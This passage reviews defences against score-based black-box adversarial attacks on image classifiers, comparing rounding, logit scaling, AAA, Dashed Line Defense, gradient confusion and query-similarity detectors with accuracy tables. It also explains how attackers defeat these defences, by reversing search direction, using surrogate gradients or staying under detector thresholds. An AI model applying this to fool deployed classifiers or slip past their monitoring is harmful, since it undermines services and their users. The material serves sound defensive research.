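Rounding is the simplest change a service can make to its outputs. If a guided step changes a probability by 0.02, a typical random step of the same length changes it by about 0.0005, so a service that reports two decimal places will usually return the same number after the random step. Longer steps and better directions help, but repeating the query does not, because rounding gives the same answer every time.

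*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the logits by a positive factor. This preserves the ranking of the classes, and therefore accuracy, but the gaps between scores no longer show how close the image is to the decision boundary. If the factor changes at random between queries, an attacker who compares two scores may see an improvement that comes only from the scaling.

A defender can also reverse the attacker's sense of progress. Let m be the margin by which the true class leads, which the attacker wants to reduce. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), a defence from 2022, divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and returns

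2τ·⌊m/τ⌋ + τ − m,

where ⌊m/τ⌋ is m/τ rounded down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 11 appears as 7 and a true margin of 8 appears as 10. An attacker who has made progress sees a worse result and discards it.

An attacker can get around this defense by searching in the opposite direction. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested a version of Square Attack that switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it stops making progress. This attack also defeats much of the protection of AAA-sine, a later version of the defense that mixes rising and falling intervals.

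Their own defence assigns two possible outputs to each interval, one that falls with the true margin and one that rises as the true margin falls. It switches between them many times within the interval. With their settings, a true margin of 10 may appear as 6.6. A better image with a margin of 9 then appears as either 6.9 or 9.9. Both values are above 6.6, so the attacker rejects the image.

The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under three versions of Square Attack, on 1,000 images that the undefended model classified correctly. The annealing version sometimes accepts a worse image to escape local optima.

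| Defence | Ordinary | Reversing | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| AAA, original | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Of the four defences, the one that worked best against the ordinary attack worked worst once the attacker reversed direction. Dashed Line Defense weakened much less, and the annealing attack that worked best against it was weak against an undefended model. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which defence is in place.

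Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack, which they describe as the strongest score-based attack in BlackboxBench. The benchmark actually ranks it behind MCG, which uses surrogates. The omission matters because their own theorem suggests that better directions would weaken the defence. If no proposal can change the margin by more than κ, a randomised version of the defence limits the success probability of an ordinary search, even with unlimited queries, to

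p^⌊(τ − κ)/κ⌋,

where p is the chance that the output falls with the true margin. For τ = 6 and p = 0.5, the limit is 0.05% if κ is 0.5 but 50% if κ is 3. Surrogate gradients produce larger changes per step, so they are more likely to carry the attacker out of an interval in one move.

### Gradient confusion

The gradient-confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues calculates which false scores would mislead an attacker most. Because the defender knows the model, it can compute the Jacobian J, whose rows are the gradients of the logits. Let a be the derivative of the margin with respect to the logits, and b the same derivative for the altered outputs. If the logits themselves change little, the true gradient is Jᵀa and the gradient the attacker sees is approximately Jᵀb. Their inner product, aᵀJJᵀb, is most negative for a given length of b when b points along −JJᵀa.

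1. Compute the model's probabilities and the target vector −JJᵀa.
2. Search for altered probabilities whose b has the largest inner product with this vector, within an ℓ1 distance of 0.5 from the true probabilities.
3. Rescale the result to add up to 1.
4. If the top class has changed, correct the probabilities so that the original class leads again.

On ImageNet, the search changes only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. The defence needs no retraining, and Javeri and colleagues put the extra inference time at about 15%.

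They tested it on 1,000 images per dataset with a limit of 1,000 queries. The attacks were the bandit attack, Square Attack, and SignHunter. On CIFAR-10 they also used BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels. The table gives success rates against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Bandit, ℓ∞ | Square, ℓ2 | Square, ℓ∞ | SignHunter, ℓ∞ | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 87.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | – |
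| Input noise | 41.5% | 24.9% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 1% |
| Output noise | 47.7% | 21.0% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 0.6% |
| Random logit scaling | 25.1% | 12.8% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 0% |
| AAA-sine | 38.1% | 9.8% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 0.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 4.2% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0% |

Gradient confusion was the best defence in three of these four columns. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, AAA-sine did better against Square Attack under ℓ∞ (26.7% attack success compared with 33.8%) and against SignHunter (15.1% compared with 21.4%).

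The defence does not reduce accuracy, but it changes the confidence scores enough that a user who relies on them would notice. On ImageNet, the altered probabilities differed from the original ones by an average ℓ1 distance of 0.58, which means that about 29% of the total probability moved to other classes. This average exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, perhaps because the rescaling and the correction of the top class come after the search. The average distance was 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.11 for input noise.

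The measured angles are also smaller than the 180 degrees of a reversed gradient. For ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. A step 50 degrees off the true gradient still makes 64% of the progress of a step along it. For random search with very short steps, Javeri and colleagues show that the chance of misjudging a proposed step is the angle divided by 180 degrees, or 28% at 50 degrees. Errors at that rate would slow an attack, but they hardly seem enough to cut success from 99% to 31%. Another possible cause is that the defence solves a new optimisation problem for every input, so the scores may jump between neighbouring images in ways that a gradient cannot describe.

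The tests against adaptive attackers are not very demanding. One attacker averages repeated outputs, which can't help against a defence that always returns the same output for the same image. The other alternates between directions, as in the attack on AAA. Their success rates on ViT-B/16 were 24.0% and 30.1%, both below the 33.8% of the ordinary ℓ∞ attack. Neither attacker exploited how this defence constructs its scores.

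None of the attacks in the paper used a surrogate. The bandit attack is guided only by similarities between neighbouring pixels and successive steps. This gap is important because attackers compute surrogate gradients on their own computers, where the defence cannot alter them. The defence also never changes the predicted label, so the attacker always learns whether an image has succeeded. It therefore could not have prevented any of the successes of the first BASES query, which uses no feedback and fooled DenseNet-121 on most images. Hard-label attacks are also unaffected because they rely only on the label, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

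Altered scores could still hurt the parts of a guided attack that use feedback, such as P-RGF's slope measurements or the comparisons GFCS uses to accept a step. Running these two attacks against gradient confusion would show how much of their advantage depends on unaltered scores.

### Detectors that look for similar queries

A service can monitor the queries it receives instead of altering its answers. A query-based attack on one photograph sends many almost identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Byun and colleagues describe detectors that store information about past queries and compare each new image against it. The service can refuse further answers once too many queries are similar.

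The number of queries matters more against a detector than it does for cost. Suppose the detector raises an alarm after 50 similar images. RGF with 50 directions needs 51 queries for its first gradient estimate, so it would be caught before it had taken a step. GFCS needed a median of 18 queries on Inception-v3, and BASES averaged two or three against targets similar to its surrogates, so most of those attacks would finish before the alarm. A much lower threshold would catch more of them but would also flag harmless users, such as people who upload successive frames of a video.

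Fu and colleagues, writing about defence, also argue that detection limits how many queries an attacker can send and so forces attackers to favour query efficiency over speed. Detectors therefore give guided attacks an advantage that they do not have when queries are only counted, except on the hard images where guided attacks also need hundreds of queries. Adaptive attacks have weakened some detectors.

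### How common is the favourable case?

Researchers disagree about how realistic the standard setting is, in which the target reveals its scores and a close surrogate is publicly available. Tashiro and colleagues argue that attackers typically cannot obtain the target's training data, and they criticize earlier surrogate-based attacks for needing it. Most experiments nevertheless use a target and surrogates trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Javeri and colleagues assume that some deployed classifiers have to return scores, but Google Photos already returned only labels in 2018.

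A guided attack may lack the target's scores or a surrogate trained on the target's classes, but either gap reduces its advantage less than the dispute suggests. Boundary-ODS, which doesn't use the target's scores, found adversarial images less than a third as far from the originals as HopSkipJump's. It kept much of that lead when its surrogates were trained on different classes.

Even the test with unrelated classes fairly strongly favored the attacker. Its surrogates were trained on roughly 130,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and shared the target's architecture family. An attacker who faces a classifier for medical scans or factory defects may have nothing comparable. But companies often build such classifiers by retraining a public network on their own images. The public network might then be a useful surrogate even though the classes and data are private, and ODS could use it without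 knowing the new labels. Testing attacks on retrained networks would show more about how vulnerable deployed classifiers are than another comparison between ImageNet models.
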